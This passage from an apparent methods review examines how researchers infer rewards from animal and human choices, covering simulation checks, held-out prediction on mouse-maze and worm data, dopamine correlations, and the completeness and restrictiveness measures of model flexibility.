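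The repetition model scores well because the learner usually sticks with an option for many choices in a row. If the better option pays 80 percent of the time, the win-stay model wrongly predicts a switch after most failures. The repetition model is wrong mainly around the reversal, and it soon recovers because the fitting procedure gives it the learner's actual earlier choices. In a simulation, it can only repeat its own earlier choices, which payouts don't affect.

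Wilson and Collins conclude that researchers should discard the repetition model despite its score. But they treat the win-stay model's worse score as a sign that it lacks something important, and suggest looking for a better model, perhaps one that combines the two.

Inferred rewards can have the same problem. If the psychologist's model rewards the mouse for repeating its last choice, that reward might predict most of a record well, because a mouse that likes food keeps using the tunnel that leads there. But a simulated mouse with only that reward would have no reason to prefer the food chamber.

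Simulation can also expose a wrong model by showing that it performs better than the learner it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins constructed a task with three pictures and three buttons, in which one button is correct for two of the pictures and another button is correct for the third. One simulated learner ignores the pictures and learns only how often each button is rewarded. A second learns a separate value for each button with each picture but chooses more noisily, so both improve at about the same rate. When Wilson and Collins fitted the second learner's model to both learners, it assigned higher probability to the first learner's choices, simply because they were less noisy. In simulation, however, the model fitted to the first learner did much better at the task than that learner had, while the model fitted to the second learner performed about as well as the second learner.

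Small discrepancies are harder to judge. In the study of recurrent neural networks and human learners, the best-fitting model reproduced the finding that people switch between options more often than the networks do, but it switched somewhat too often in both cases. Wilson and Collins ask researchers to show readers where a model fails and how that might affect the conclusions, but they offer no rule for when a model is good enough.

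### What researchers should report

Wilson and Collins recommend comparing the favored model with serious competitors and putting as much effort into fitting them. They also recommend looking for the effect in simple summaries of the data first, because in their experience modeling rarely reveals a process that isn't visible there. If a paper's main conclusion is that one model beats another, the main text should include the confusion matrix and the number of participants that each model fits best. Papers that interpret parameters should show the whole distribution of estimates, the correlations between them and the results of parameter recovery. This applies to established models too, since a model that worked in one experiment or population may not work in another.

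Model and parameter recovery are now common, according to *Effect size assumptions*. *The value of confidence* reports model recovery in both directions, and *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* reports parameter recovery, model recovery and simulations of the fitted model.

### Simulated agents that break the model's assumptions

Wilson and Collins call even successful recovery a best-case scenario. The researcher fits the same model that generated the simulated data, so the test shows that the method works if the model is true. The process that produces real behavior is probably much more complicated.

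For example, a psychologist who assumes that moving earns nothing in the two-chamber box could simulate animals for which this is true and recover their rewards for staying. But if the real animal cares only about moving between chambers, the method will still return rewards for staying, and an animal simulated with those rewards will make the same choices as the real one. Model recovery would reveal the problem only if the psychologist thought to include a model for each assumption, and the two models would then fit every data set equally well.

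The reward made from the logarithm of the policy also passes these checks. If the psychologist simulates an agent with this reward, the method recovers the same reward, and simulating behavior from it reproduces the original percentages. Passing these checks therefore doesn't rule out curve fitting.

Researchers can learn more by simulating agents that violate the model's assumptions. Wilson and Collins simulated gamblers whose choices depended on a preference for the left-hand machine as well as on what they had learned. A model without this preference recovered the learning rate and the noise poorly, and adding the preference greatly improved both estimates.

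To see why, suppose the gambler has learned the machines' values, 0.8 and 0.2, and adds 0.4 to the value of whichever machine is on the left. If the noise σ is 0.2, the gambler picks the better machine 99 percent of the time when it is on the left and 73 percent when it is on the right. If each side has the better machine equally often, the average is 86 percent. A model without the side preference needs a σ of 0.33 to produce this average. If the researcher had instead fixed σ at 0.2 and estimated the reward, the side preference would have made the gambler seem to care about 40 percent less about the payouts than is really the case.

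In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested more serious errors about the planner. They used simulated agents because researchers don't know a real person's reward and so can't tell whether they inferred it correctly. They biased the agents by altering the Bellman equation, so that some looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and some overestimated their control over random events.

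Chan and colleagues' simplest environments had ten states and two actions. Three of the states could have a reward, with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate rewards. An observer watched up to 30 steps and assigned a probability to each candidate. The observer's score was the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. Treating all 64 candidates as equally likely would score 4.2, and giving the true one a probability of one half would score 0.7. An observer that was confident in a wrong reward and gave the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 would score 6.9, which is worse than treating all the candidates as equally likely.

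Chan and colleagues found that when the observer assumed softly optimal choice but the agent had some other bias, the inference was often so bad that it could be better to ignore the behavior and keep the initial probabilities. Assuming the wrong planner worsened the inference far more than switching from one correctly modeled bias to another. They found the same pattern in a simulated driving task.

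In one of their examples, an agent on a grid can go to a nearby reward or a larger one farther away. It looks at most four steps ahead, so it never considers the larger reward and goes to the nearby one. An observer who assumes the agent can see both mistakes its short horizon for a preference and concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

When the observer assumed the correct planner, biased agents were sometimes more informative than rational ones. In the driving task, a car has to merge between two others, and the observer considers four possible values for how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the value, so the observer scored 1.383, almost exactly the 1.386 it would get by guessing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and the observer's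 score improved to 0.690. In the simplest environments, every bias except a distorted response to gains and losses had some setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. But Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each bias for this comparison, and many other settings made inference harder.

Chan and colleagues also found that an approximately correct model of the planner was often enough. An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed softly optimal choice. Even an observer that mistook a limited planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, did better. These results are more encouraging than the theorems showing that small errors about discounting can ruin the inferred reward. However, the theorems allow any reward, while the simulations gave the observer a short list that always included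 the true one, and researchers studying real people have no such list.

Researchers can still use this method to find out how much a conclusion depends on the planner. Suppose a psychologist infers that a mouse in a maze prefers nearby grain to distant cheese. The psychologist could simulate mice that prefer cheese but look only a few steps ahead, discount delayed rewards steeply or don't know the way, then analyze their choices in the same way as the real mouse's. If some of the simulated mice also seem to prefer grain, the psychologist needs to find out how far ahead the real mouse plans, or what it knows about the maze, before claiming to know which food it likes better.

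## Predicting held-out behavior in the same environment

Simulations can show whether a method would find the right reward if its assumptions were true. To find out how well a fitted model describes real animals, researchers usually test it on data they didn't use to fit it. The psychologist might fit a reward to the mouse's first 80 choices and use it to predict the other 20. This guards against the ordinary kind of curve fitting, in which a model with too many adjustable parts matches accidents in the first 80 choices that are unlikely to recur in the other 20.

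It is less clear that held-out prediction answers the critics of inferred rewards. Several teams have modeled the same recordings of mice in a maze, first without inferred rewards and then with increasingly flexible ones, so their work helps show what such a test can establish.

### Mice in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a cage to a dark maze and left each mouse alone with it for seven hours. The maze branches like a tree, with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, for a total of 127 locations. A mouse passes through up to six junctions to get from the single entrance to a dead end. For ten thirsty mice, a port in one dead end gave a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. Nine other mice had water in the cage and none in the maze.

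All ten thirsty mice found the water port within about half an hour, and after about ten drinks they often took the shortest route to it. But they spent 84 percent of their time in the maze exploring, and only the rest going to the water or the exit. The mice with no water to find explored for 95 percent of their time. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the mice found patrolling rewarding in itself.

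Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how well they could predict an exploring mouse's next move without assuming any reward. At a junction, a mouse can take either of the two corridors ahead or turn back. A *Markov chain* predicts the choice from the last few locations by counting what the mouse did after the same sequence before. They added one to each count so that a move the mouse hadn't yet made wouldn't get a probability of zero. If the mouse had gone left five times, right twice and back never after a given sequence, the predicted probabilities would be 6/10, 3/10 and 1/10.

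Longer sequences contain more information but occur less often. There are 189 possible sequences of two locations ending at a junction and 15,309 of six, which is about as many as the moves a typical mouse made in a night. When the chain used more than two locations for every prediction, it predicted new data less accurately. Rosenberg and colleagues got the best results by using long sequences only where they were common. The sequences in these chains averaged about four locations.

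Rosenberg and colleagues fitted the chains to 80 percent of each mouse's record and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times with a different fifth held out. The score was the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the chain assigned to the mouse's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and guessing among three corridors scores 1.585 bits. The chains scored 1.237 bits, which means they typically gave the actual choice a probability of 42 percent instead of 33. The researchers published their data and invited others to do better.

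An even simpler model used only four numbers: how often a mouse keeps going instead of turning back (one number for each of the two ways of entering a T-junction), how often it alternates left and right turns, and how often it turns off a straight corridor. This model scored about 18 percent worse than the Markov chains, but it explained much of how the mice explored. A simulated mouse that followed these four tendencies searched the maze 87 percent as efficiently as the real mice, while one that turned at random reached 60 percent.

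The four-number model also reproduced a pattern that looks like a preference for certain places. Mice without water in the maze visited the outer dead ends 2.2 times as often as the inner ones. For the simulated mouse, whose choices didn't depend on where it was, the ratio was 1.97. Most of the apparent preference can therefore come from turning habits combined with the shape of the maze. A researcher who fitted a reward to each location might instead conclude that mice like the edge of the maze.

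### Reward models of the same mice

Thirst, tiredness and curiosity change over a night, so a single fixed reward is unlikely to describe these mice well. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change gradually during each trip into the maze. Their reward for being at location s at time t is

r(s,t) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s)

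Each u is a "goal map," which assigns a number to every location, and each α sets how much that map matters at a given moment. The model penalizes sudden changes in α. For the thirsty mice, one map had a high reward at the water port and the other at the exit. The water map dominated at the start of a trip, and after about six seconds the exit became more rewarding. The mice that weren't thirsty also had an exit map, but in their other map, reward was spread over much of the maze.

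This model restricts the reward considerably. The trips lasted about 20 time steps, so a separate reward for every location at every step would have required about 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights require about 294. However, the data were unusually uniform because Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering program to select similar trips, so the held-out trips resembled the training trips by design. They also used the held-out trips when choosing the number of maps, which gives their model a small advantage over its rivals.

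Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, used much longer and less selected records. In their model, the mouse switches between hidden modes, each with its own reward. The chance of switching can depend on the mouse's location, and the reward can depend on both its current and previous locations. With three modes, and without being given the water port's location, the method found one reward that was high at the port, one that was high near the exit and one that favored exploring. In the exploring mode, a mouse at the port got more reward for leaving than for staying, which makes sense because the port gave no more water for 90 seconds.

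The model in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) also has three rewards, but a neural network sets the weight of each one at every step. The network carries a summary of the whole record so far, so the researcher doesn't have to choose how many past locations matter. The network also makes the model much more flexible. The three rewards contain about 1,500 numbers, and a slightly larger version of the network has about 50,000. Sheng and colleagues reported an average held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 for their model and −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model, where values closer to zero are better.

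| Model | Data | Held out | Rivals on these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | 200 similar trips by thirsty mice, 207 by the others | 20% of trips | Random choice and two methods with a fixed reward |
| Ke and colleagues | 238 records of 500 steps from thirsty mice | 20% of records | A fixed reward and simpler versions of their own model |
| Sheng and colleagues | The same 238 records | Each fifth in turn | Two methods with a fixed reward and Ke and colleagues' model |

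Every competing model in the table except random choice infers a reward. The comparisons show that models with changing rewards predict these mice's behavior better than models with fixed ones, and that taking more of the past into account helps. But none of them compares a reward model with Rosenberg and colleagues' Markov chains, or any other serious reward-free model, on the same decisions, so they can't show that assuming a reward improves the predictions.

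The improvement from −0.73 to −0.65 may also overstate how well the model predicts behavior. At each step, the input to Sheng and colleagues' network includes the action the mouse takes at that step, and they don't say whether they withheld it when they computed the held-out scores. If they left it in, the model was using the action it was supposed to predict. In the extreme case, the three rewards could each favor a different corridor, and the network could give all the weight to the reward that favored the corridor the mouse took. The score would then be nearly perfect without the model having predicted anything.

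Held-out prediction didn't settle how many goals the mice had, either. Sheng and colleagues' score improved from −0.87 with one reward to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They chose three because the maze offers two obvious goals besides exploring, the gains were getting smaller, and Ke and colleagues had used three. They also warn that adding too many rewards breaks behavior into fragments that nobody can name. These reasons are sensible, but they mean the list of water, home and exploration comes partly from the researchers' judgment.

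### Why the published scores can't be compared

The reward models' scores can't be compared directly with the Markov chains' scores because they cover different decisions. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only choices at junctions, while the reward models' records also include dead ends, where the mouse can only turn back and any sensible model predicts its move perfectly. Converted to natural logarithms, the Markov chains' score of 1.237 bits is a log-likelihood of −0.86, which seems worse than the reward models' −0.73 and −0.65. But if a quarter of all steps began at dead ends, including them would raise the Markov chains' score to −0.64, even with the same predictions at junctions.

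Rosenberg and colleagues also left out direct runs to the water and the exit, reasoning that a mouse's moves are fully predictable during such a run. But they identified the runs by where they ended, and that information isn't available to a model that predicts one step at a time when a run begins. Including these runs might therefore improve or worsen the Markov chains' average score.

It would be easy to make a fair comparison by fitting the Markov chains to the same 238 records, holding out the same fifths and scoring every step. If the chains did as well as the reward models, the rewards would add nothing to the prediction of these mice in this maze. If the reward models did better, the next step would be to test whether a reward-free model with the same modes and memory could match them.

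### A reward model that reduces to a reward-free one

Ke and colleagues' own mathematics goes a long way toward answering that question. They compare their model with the *autoregressive hidden Markov model*, which neuroscientists often use to divide behavior into segments. It also has hidden modes, but it has no rewards. For each mode z, it directly specifies the probability that an animal in state s moves next to state s′:

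p(s′|s,z)

In the version of the reward model without history, each mode's reward produces a policy, and the environment turns the chosen action into a new state. The probability of moving to s′ is therefore

Σ p(s′|s,a) π(a|s,z)

where the sum runs over the actions. Now suppose that the environment is deterministic and each action leads to a different state. Only one action can lead to s′, and it always does, so every other term in the sum is zero. What remains is π(a|s,z), the probability of that action, which is the same quantity that the reward-free model specifies directly. Ke and colleagues conclude that their model then reduces to the reward-free one. If the chance of switching modes depends on the animal's state, it corresponds to an extended version of the reward-free model with the same feature.

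The labyrinth meets this condition, since each corridor leads to one place. But Ke and colleagues compared the two kinds of model only on another data set, Markowitz and colleagues' recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena. A program had divided the mice's movements into short units called syllables, such as grooming, sniffing and running. Ke and colleagues treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action. They fitted the models to 80 percent of 159 sequences and tested them on the rest. All four versions of the reward model predicted the held-out sequences better than both reward-free models, which Ke and colleagues took as a sign that learning rewards helps explain behavior.

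This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their derivation. In the version that did best, each mode had a reward for every pair of syllables. With nine syllables, each mode had 81 rewards to account for 72 free probabilities, so the rewards could produce any policy the reward-free model could, provided the policy had no zero probabilities. The difference in the models' scores therefore probably comes from how the programs fitted them. One search may have stopped at a lower local maximum, or calculating the policy through a reward may have smoothed the estimates and reduced overfitting. Smoothing would be a practical advantage, but researchers can smooth a reward-free model too.

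### What held-out prediction tests

The same problem arises whenever the reward is unrestricted. Suppose the psychologist records another 100 choices by the mouse in the two-chamber box, and it takes the striped tunnel 68 times. Under the food reward, the log-likelihood of these choices is

68 log 0.71 + 32 log 0.29 = −62.9

The score is also −62.9 when the logarithm of the old policy is used as the reward, and under a model in which the mouse has a 71 percent habit and no reward. The score depends only on the probability of each choice, and all three models give the same probabilities.

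When rewards are unrestricted, held-out prediction tests only the policy. A good score shows that the model has captured regularities in behavior that continue beyond the training data, but it gives no reason to prefer the inferred reward over any other reward that produces the same policy, including the logarithm of the policy itself. The same is true of models with hidden modes. Ke and colleagues calculate each mode's policy from that mode's reward alone, so replacing every reward with the logarithm of the policy it produces would give exactly the same held-out score.

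Requiring the reward to depend only on location would normally help, as it did for the animal that moved between chambers A and B. The labyrinth, however, is an unfortunate place to test such a reward. If a mouse moves to a neighboring location at every step, its odds of going to x instead of y depend on the difference between their long-run values, V(x) − V(y). That animal compared the same two places from both chambers, so its choices could conflict. In the labyrinth, no two junctions offer a choice between the same two places, and because the maze has no loops, the comparisons can't conflict indirectly either. We can therefore find values that match any set of odds. The reward for each location then follows from the soft Bellman equation:

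r(s) = V(s) − σ log Σ exp(βV(s′)/σ)

where the sum runs over the locations next to s. So in this maze, even a reward that depends only on location can reproduce any softly optimal policy that depends only on location, provided it has no zero probabilities.

Ashwood and colleagues' model has less freedom. It lets the mouse stay where it is, so two neighboring junctions offer some of the same choices, and it ties the rewards at different times together. Many policies would therefore contradict it. Held-out prediction could provide evidence about the reward if this model were compared with a reward-free model whose choice probabilities also varied with location and time. If the reward model predicted new trips with 294 numbers as well as the reward-free model did with thousands of freely fitted probabilities, that would be a real success for the two goal maps.

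Ke and colleagues tested whether their method could recover known rewards, using a simulated agent that switched between seeking water and going home on a five-by-five grid. Only the full model recovered both rewards accurately. But this doesn't guarantee that the method can recover a mouse's rewards in the labyrinth. The grid has loops, and the simulated agent could stay in place, so its choices narrow down a location-based reward much more than a mouse's choices in the labyrinth do.

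Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, fit the animal's choices first and calculate a reward afterward, as IQ-Learn does. Their model predicts behavior in the same environment without using the reward, so the success of those predictions can't be evidence for the reward.

Held-out prediction is still useful for questions about the policy. Ke and colleagues predicted the labyrinth mice's behavior better using four locations than using two, and Rosenberg and colleagues' best Markov chains also used about four on average. Both results suggest that a mouse's next move depends on more than its current location. With the syllables, however, adding history made Ke and colleagues' predictions worse. They suggest this may be because they merged repeated syllables and dropped rare ones when preparing the data. Whatever the cause,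 the syllable result shows that held-out prediction can count against the hypothesis that history matters.

The names of the inferred goals need more care. A reward map that peaks at the water port doesn't by itself show that the mouse wants water, even if the program had no information about the port. A reward-free model with three modes could also have a mode in which the mouse heads for the port, and a researcher would naturally call it "going for water." We have good reason to think the mice wanted water, because the experimenters had deprived them of it and the mice drank when they found it, but that evidence is separate from the held-out score.

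### Worms in a temperature gradient

The roundworm *C. elegans*, when raised at a constant temperature, later moves toward that temperature if it had plenty of food there and avoids it if it had none. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) used held-out prediction to find out what information the worms rely on to do this. They raised worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 of them at a time on plates that were warmer at one end, and tracked each worm for an hour.

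A crawling worm tends to keep going the way it is already going. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore started with the probability p(s′|s) that a worm would move from state s to state s′ through inertia alone. They assumed that the worm changes these probabilities to reach more valuable states, but pays a cost for departing from its natural motion. The best policy then has a simple form:

π(s′|s) is proportional to p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

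Here v(s′) is the long-run value of the next state. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated v from the tracks and required similar states to have similar values. They divided the data into nine parts and tested the model on each part after fitting it to the other eight.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared two definitions of the worm's state, one with only the temperature and one that also included how fast the temperature was changing as the worm moved. The second predicted the held-out movements of fed worms better (p = 0.0002), and they concluded that fed worms use both kinds of information. Their hypothesis could have failed this test, because the same data had to determine values for many more states, which could easily have made the predictions worse.

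However, a better prediction doesn't by itself show that the worm senses the change. A worm crawling toward the warm end will probably be warmer a moment later whatever it wants, so knowing how its temperature is changing helps predict what its temperature will be next. Some of the second version's advantage may come from this.

Other experiments in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study make the conclusion more convincing. In fed worms, the fitted values favored warming below 20°C and cooling above it. This pattern disappeared in worms without the AFD neurons, which earlier research had shown respond to changes in temperature, and those worms moved toward the cold. The pattern was also missing in starved worms, but it remained in worms without AWC, a different pair of temperature-sensing neurons. All these worms have inertia, so inertia alone can't explain why only some of them show the pattern.

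The cross-validation thus supports a claim about which variables a model of fed worms needs, and the neurons support the claim that the worms sense them. Neither shows that worms pursue a reward. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated the reward after estimating the values, using

r(s) = v(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

This formula gives a reward for any values whatever, so the held-out test couldn't have rejected the reward separately.

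The policy formula is easier to disprove because it gives each state a single value, which has to account for the worm's movements into that state from every other state. Many patterns of movement would violate this constraint. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested their results against shuffled temperature records, which represented worms wandering without a strategy, and the patterns they found were very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). But a worm can have a strategy without maximizing anything. A stronger comparison would be a reward-free model that used the same two variables and let the worm's response to them take any smooth form.

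### Agreement with dopamine

Brain recordings offer evidence from outside the behavior. Markowitz and colleagues measured dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, while their mice wandered around the arena. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred rewards from the mice's syllables alone and found that the average reward for each transition correlated at about 0.3 with the average dopamine level. Ke and colleagues found correlations between 0.04 and 0.48 for the five modes in their model of the same experiment. The fitting programs didn't use the dopamine measurements, so the agreement wasn't built into the fit. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation. Adding a shaping bonus to the reward would also change the correlation without changing the predicted behavior, so the result depends partly on which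 of the equivalent rewards the program returns. Wu and colleagues don't claim to recover a unique true reward. It would help to know whether the inferred rewards correlate with dopamine more strongly than the logarithms of the transition probabilities do. If they don't, dopamine may only reflect how often the mice make each transition, and the agreement would give no special support to the inferred reward.

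## Comparing reward models with rivals and with random data

A model can predict held-out choices well simply because it could have predicted almost anything. Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that readers need to know more than whether a theory fits the data. They also need to know how many outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether any other outcome was likely. Roberts and Pashler could find no theory in psychology that had been supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress.

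The animal in the two-chamber box shows why all three matter. If its reward depends only on the chamber, it must choose B equally often from A and from B, which means many outcomes would contradict the model. But the data must be precise enough to detect them. If the animal chose B 8 times out of 10 from A and 9 times out of 10 from B, the difference could easily be luck, though luck would be a very unlikely explanation for the same percentages over 1,000 choices from each chamber. Finding equal percentages would also do little to support the reward model if everyone had already expected them for some other reason.

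### Charging for flexibility

Suppose the psychologist records 100 choices from each chamber, and the animal moves 80 times from A and stays 90 times in B. The best the chamber-only model can do is to predict B 85 percent of the time from both chambers. Its log-likelihood is

170 log 0.85 + 30 log 0.15 = −84.54

A saturated model has a separate probability for each chamber and reaches

80 log 0.8 + 20 log 0.2 + 90 log 0.9 + 10 log 0.1 = −82.55

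The saturated model always fits at least as well, so a fair comparison has to penalize it for its extra parameter. Statisticians have several ways to do this.

The *likelihood ratio test* statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods, or 3.99. If the chamber-only model were true, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual standard the test narrowly rejects the model. BIC, the score from the model recovery tests, adds a penalty of log 200, or 5.30, for the extra parameter. This penalty is larger than 3.99, so BIC narrowly favors the chamber-only model.

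The two methods disagree because the test has the same false-alarm rate however much data there is, while BIC's penalty grows with the amount of data. With 1,000 choices from each chamber and the same percentages, the improvement in fit would be 39.9 and the penalty only 7.6, so the two methods would agree.

BIC roughly approximates the *marginal likelihood*, the probability a model assigns to the data before it is fitted. This is the likelihood averaged over all the parameter values the model allows, weighted by their prior probability. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, explains that this averaging automatically penalizes flexibility because a model with a wide prior puts much of its probability on parameter values that fit poorly. If every choice probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the chamber-only model's marginal likelihood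 is 1.15 times its rival's, which is practically a tie.

However, the answer depends on the prior. Suppose the saturated model is the one with a moving cost, and the psychologist gives the cost a bell-shaped prior centered on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the data favor including the cost by about 2 to 1. With a standard deviation of 10, they favor leaving it out by about 7 to 1, because the prior puts most of its probability on enormous costs that fit the data poorly. A psychologist who chose the prior after seeing the data could get either result.

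Calculation can't settle which method is right, because the two are used to answer different questions. In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, Navarro (2019) notes that supporters of cross-validation and of marginal likelihoods disagree about which prediction problem model selection should solve, and asks what model selection is for when researchers know all their models are wrong. For the animal in the box, the sensible conclusion is that 200 choices are too few to tell whether it minds moving.

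### Models that no fit score can separate

Some models would stay tied no matter how many choices the psychologist collected. A model with a reward for being in B and a penalty for moving has a log-likelihood of −82.55. So does a model that uses the logarithm of the policy as the reward, and so does one that consists of only the two percentages, with no reward. Three models of these kinds also tied on the mouse's held-out choices.

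Penalizing flexibility doesn't break the tie. Each model has two free parameters, so BIC penalizes them equally. The marginal likelihoods could differ if the psychologist expected moving costs to be small, because that prior would make some pairs of percentages more likely than others. But the psychologist could give the bare percentages the same prior, which would make the marginal likelihoods equal again.

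Comparison with rivals can therefore support a reward only when the reward model is more restricted than its rivals and still predicts as well. To judge that, we need to know how much of the predictable behavior a model captures and how much possible behavior it rules out. Drew Fudenberg and other economists have developed a measure of each.

### Completeness

A model's error is hard to interpret on its own because some behavior is unpredictable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that predicting the direction of a stock price correctly 55 percent of the time would be a striking success, while the same accuracy for the movement of the Earth would be dismal. They propose measuring how far a model gets from a naive guess toward the best possible prediction:

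completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

A lookup table provides an estimate of the lowest achievable error. For each situation in the experiment, the table predicts the average response in the training data, with no theory about why people respond that way. The method works when there are many observations of each situation.

In the two-chamber box, a naive guess of 50 percent is off from the animal's true percentages by 30 and 40 points, while the chamber-only model is off by 5 points on each. The model removes 98 percent of the avoidable squared error, so it is 98 percent complete.

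Completeness depends on what the researcher recorded. If hunger drove the animal's choices, as in the earlier example, a lookup table that listed only the chambers would miss it. A model with a penalty for moving would then be 100 percent complete and still wrong. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* acknowledges that completeness changes with the chosen features and the data set.

Researchers can use the measure to decide where to look for a better theory. The model in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) captures over 90 percent of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries or between payments at different times, but 70 percent in choices between options with several attributes. The paper therefore considers alternative models mainly for the last kind of choice.

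### Restrictiveness

A lookup table is complete by design, so completeness can't show that a theory is good. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2026), add a measure that uses no real behavior. They generate many random data sets, fit the model to each and compare its average error with that of a naive baseline:

restrictiveness = model's average error on random data / baseline's average error on random data

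A model that can fit anything scores 0. One that fits random data no better than the baseline scores 1.

We can calculate restrictiveness exactly for the two-chamber box. Suppose the random data are pairs of probabilities of choosing chamber B, a when starting from A and b when starting from B, with every pair equally likely. The chamber-only model has to use one probability for both, and the best choice is their average. Its squared error is (a − b)²/4, which averages 1/24. This is half the average squared error of guessing 50 percent, which is 1/12, so the model's restrictiveness is 0.5.

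| Model of the animal | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping bonus of adjustable size | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Reward for each chamber | 1 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Same probability of choosing B everywhere, no reward | 1 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Reward for each chamber and a moving cost | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Logarithm of the policy as the reward | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| A probability for each chamber, no reward | 2 | 0 | 100% |

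Adding the penalty for moving raises completeness from 98 to 100 percent but removes all the restrictiveness, because the model would then reach 100 percent whatever the animal did. The chamber-only model reached 98 percent while ruling out most conceivable behavior. This comparison doesn't prove that the animal enjoys moving as much as staying.

The measures in the table cannot distinguish between models that allow the same policies. A model with a reward for each chamber allows exactly the same policies as a reward-free rule that the animal chooses B equally often everywhere. The two models get identical scores, so the table gives no reason to prefer the reward model.

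Earlier measures of flexibility used the fraction of data sets a model can fit exactly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang use two models to show how this can mislead. Each fits exactly half of all possible data sets. The first requires an outcome to be higher in one situation than in another. The second allows only outcomes that fall in every second square of a fine checkerboard, so it always comes close to the data even when it doesn't fit exactly. Restrictiveness is about 0.30 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

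Restrictiveness also differs in purpose from BIC. BIC is meant to guard against fitting a complicated model to too little data, so its penalty depends on the number of observations. Restrictiveness does not depend on how much data the researcher has.

### What the measures show about models of choice

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang applied both measures to the amounts of money that 179 people considered as good as each of 25 lotteries, known as certainty equivalents. In the version of *prospect theory* they tested, a prize z has the value z^α, and a probability p has the weight

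w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

When α and δ are 1 and γ is 0.5, a 10 percent chance of $100 is worth $25 to the person, and a 90 percent chance is worth $75. If all three parameters are 1, the lottery is worth its average payout, which served as the baseline. A rival theory, *disappointment aversion*, gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent.

They required the random data to be minimally sensible, with a certainty equivalent that lay between the two prizes and rose when a prize or its chances improved. They also analyzed people's first moves in 466 simple games, comparing several models with a baseline of random play. In one of these models, the player is softly optimal, wants the payoffs the experimenters offered, and expects the opponent to choose at random. Only the amount of noise is adjustable.

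| Model | Behavior | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Valuing lotteries | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | Valuing lotteries | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |
| Softly optimal player | First moves in games | 1 | 0.97 | 73% |

Prospect theory captures 95 percent of predictable behavior, but this is less impressive than it looks, because even with only three parameters the theory can come close to almost any sensible pattern of valuations. The model of a softly optimal player captures a smaller share but could hardly have fitted random data. Critics of inferred rewards ask for this kind of success, although here the experimenters supplied the reward by setting the payoffs.

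A theory can be flexible in one experiment and restrictive in another. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.57 for lotteries with three outcomes and 0.83 for lotteries with six. Similarly, a reward for each location rules out many behaviors in the two-chamber box, but its restrictiveness would be 0 for location-based policies in the branching labyrinth. Researchers can make the same reward hypothesis easier to refute by choosing a better environment.

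An elaborate theory can also be restrictive without predicting well. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang used a model of how news travels through a village's social network to predict how many households in 43 Indian villages would take up microfinance. The model had four parameters and a restrictiveness of 0.93, but its completeness was only 7 percent. A linear model based on the network centrality of the first people to hear the news did better on both measures.

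### The flexibility of the researcher

A published model may be restrictive even though the process that produced it was not. If the psychologist would have added a moving cost, a hunger variable or changing noise to fit whatever the animal did, measuring the restrictiveness of the final model misses most of the freedom they had. Fudenberg, Gao and You (*Could It Have Fit Anything?*, 2026) extend the measure to the whole procedure. They run the procedure on random data, including both the choice of model and the fitting, and test the result on new cases from the same random pattern.

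Their procedures included two ways of using the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write a program that predicts certainty equivalents. In one, the model wrote the program without running any code. In the other, it worked as an agent that could test its ideas on the data for up to 20 rounds. Both procedures were about 99 percent complete on the human data, though these data are public and may have been in the model's training set. With 100 random observations, the first procedure had a restrictiveness of 0.328 and the agent only 0.025.

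The programs fitted to human data do not show this on their own. In all ten fits, both procedures chose a formula from the family that includes prospect theory. On random data, the first procedure still chose that family 92 percent of the time, while the agent chose it 10 percent of the time and otherwise found a formula that fitted better. Because the agent readily chose other formulas when they fitted better, its choice of this family for the human data is informative. Its good fit to the human data is uninformative, because it would have fitted nearly any data well.

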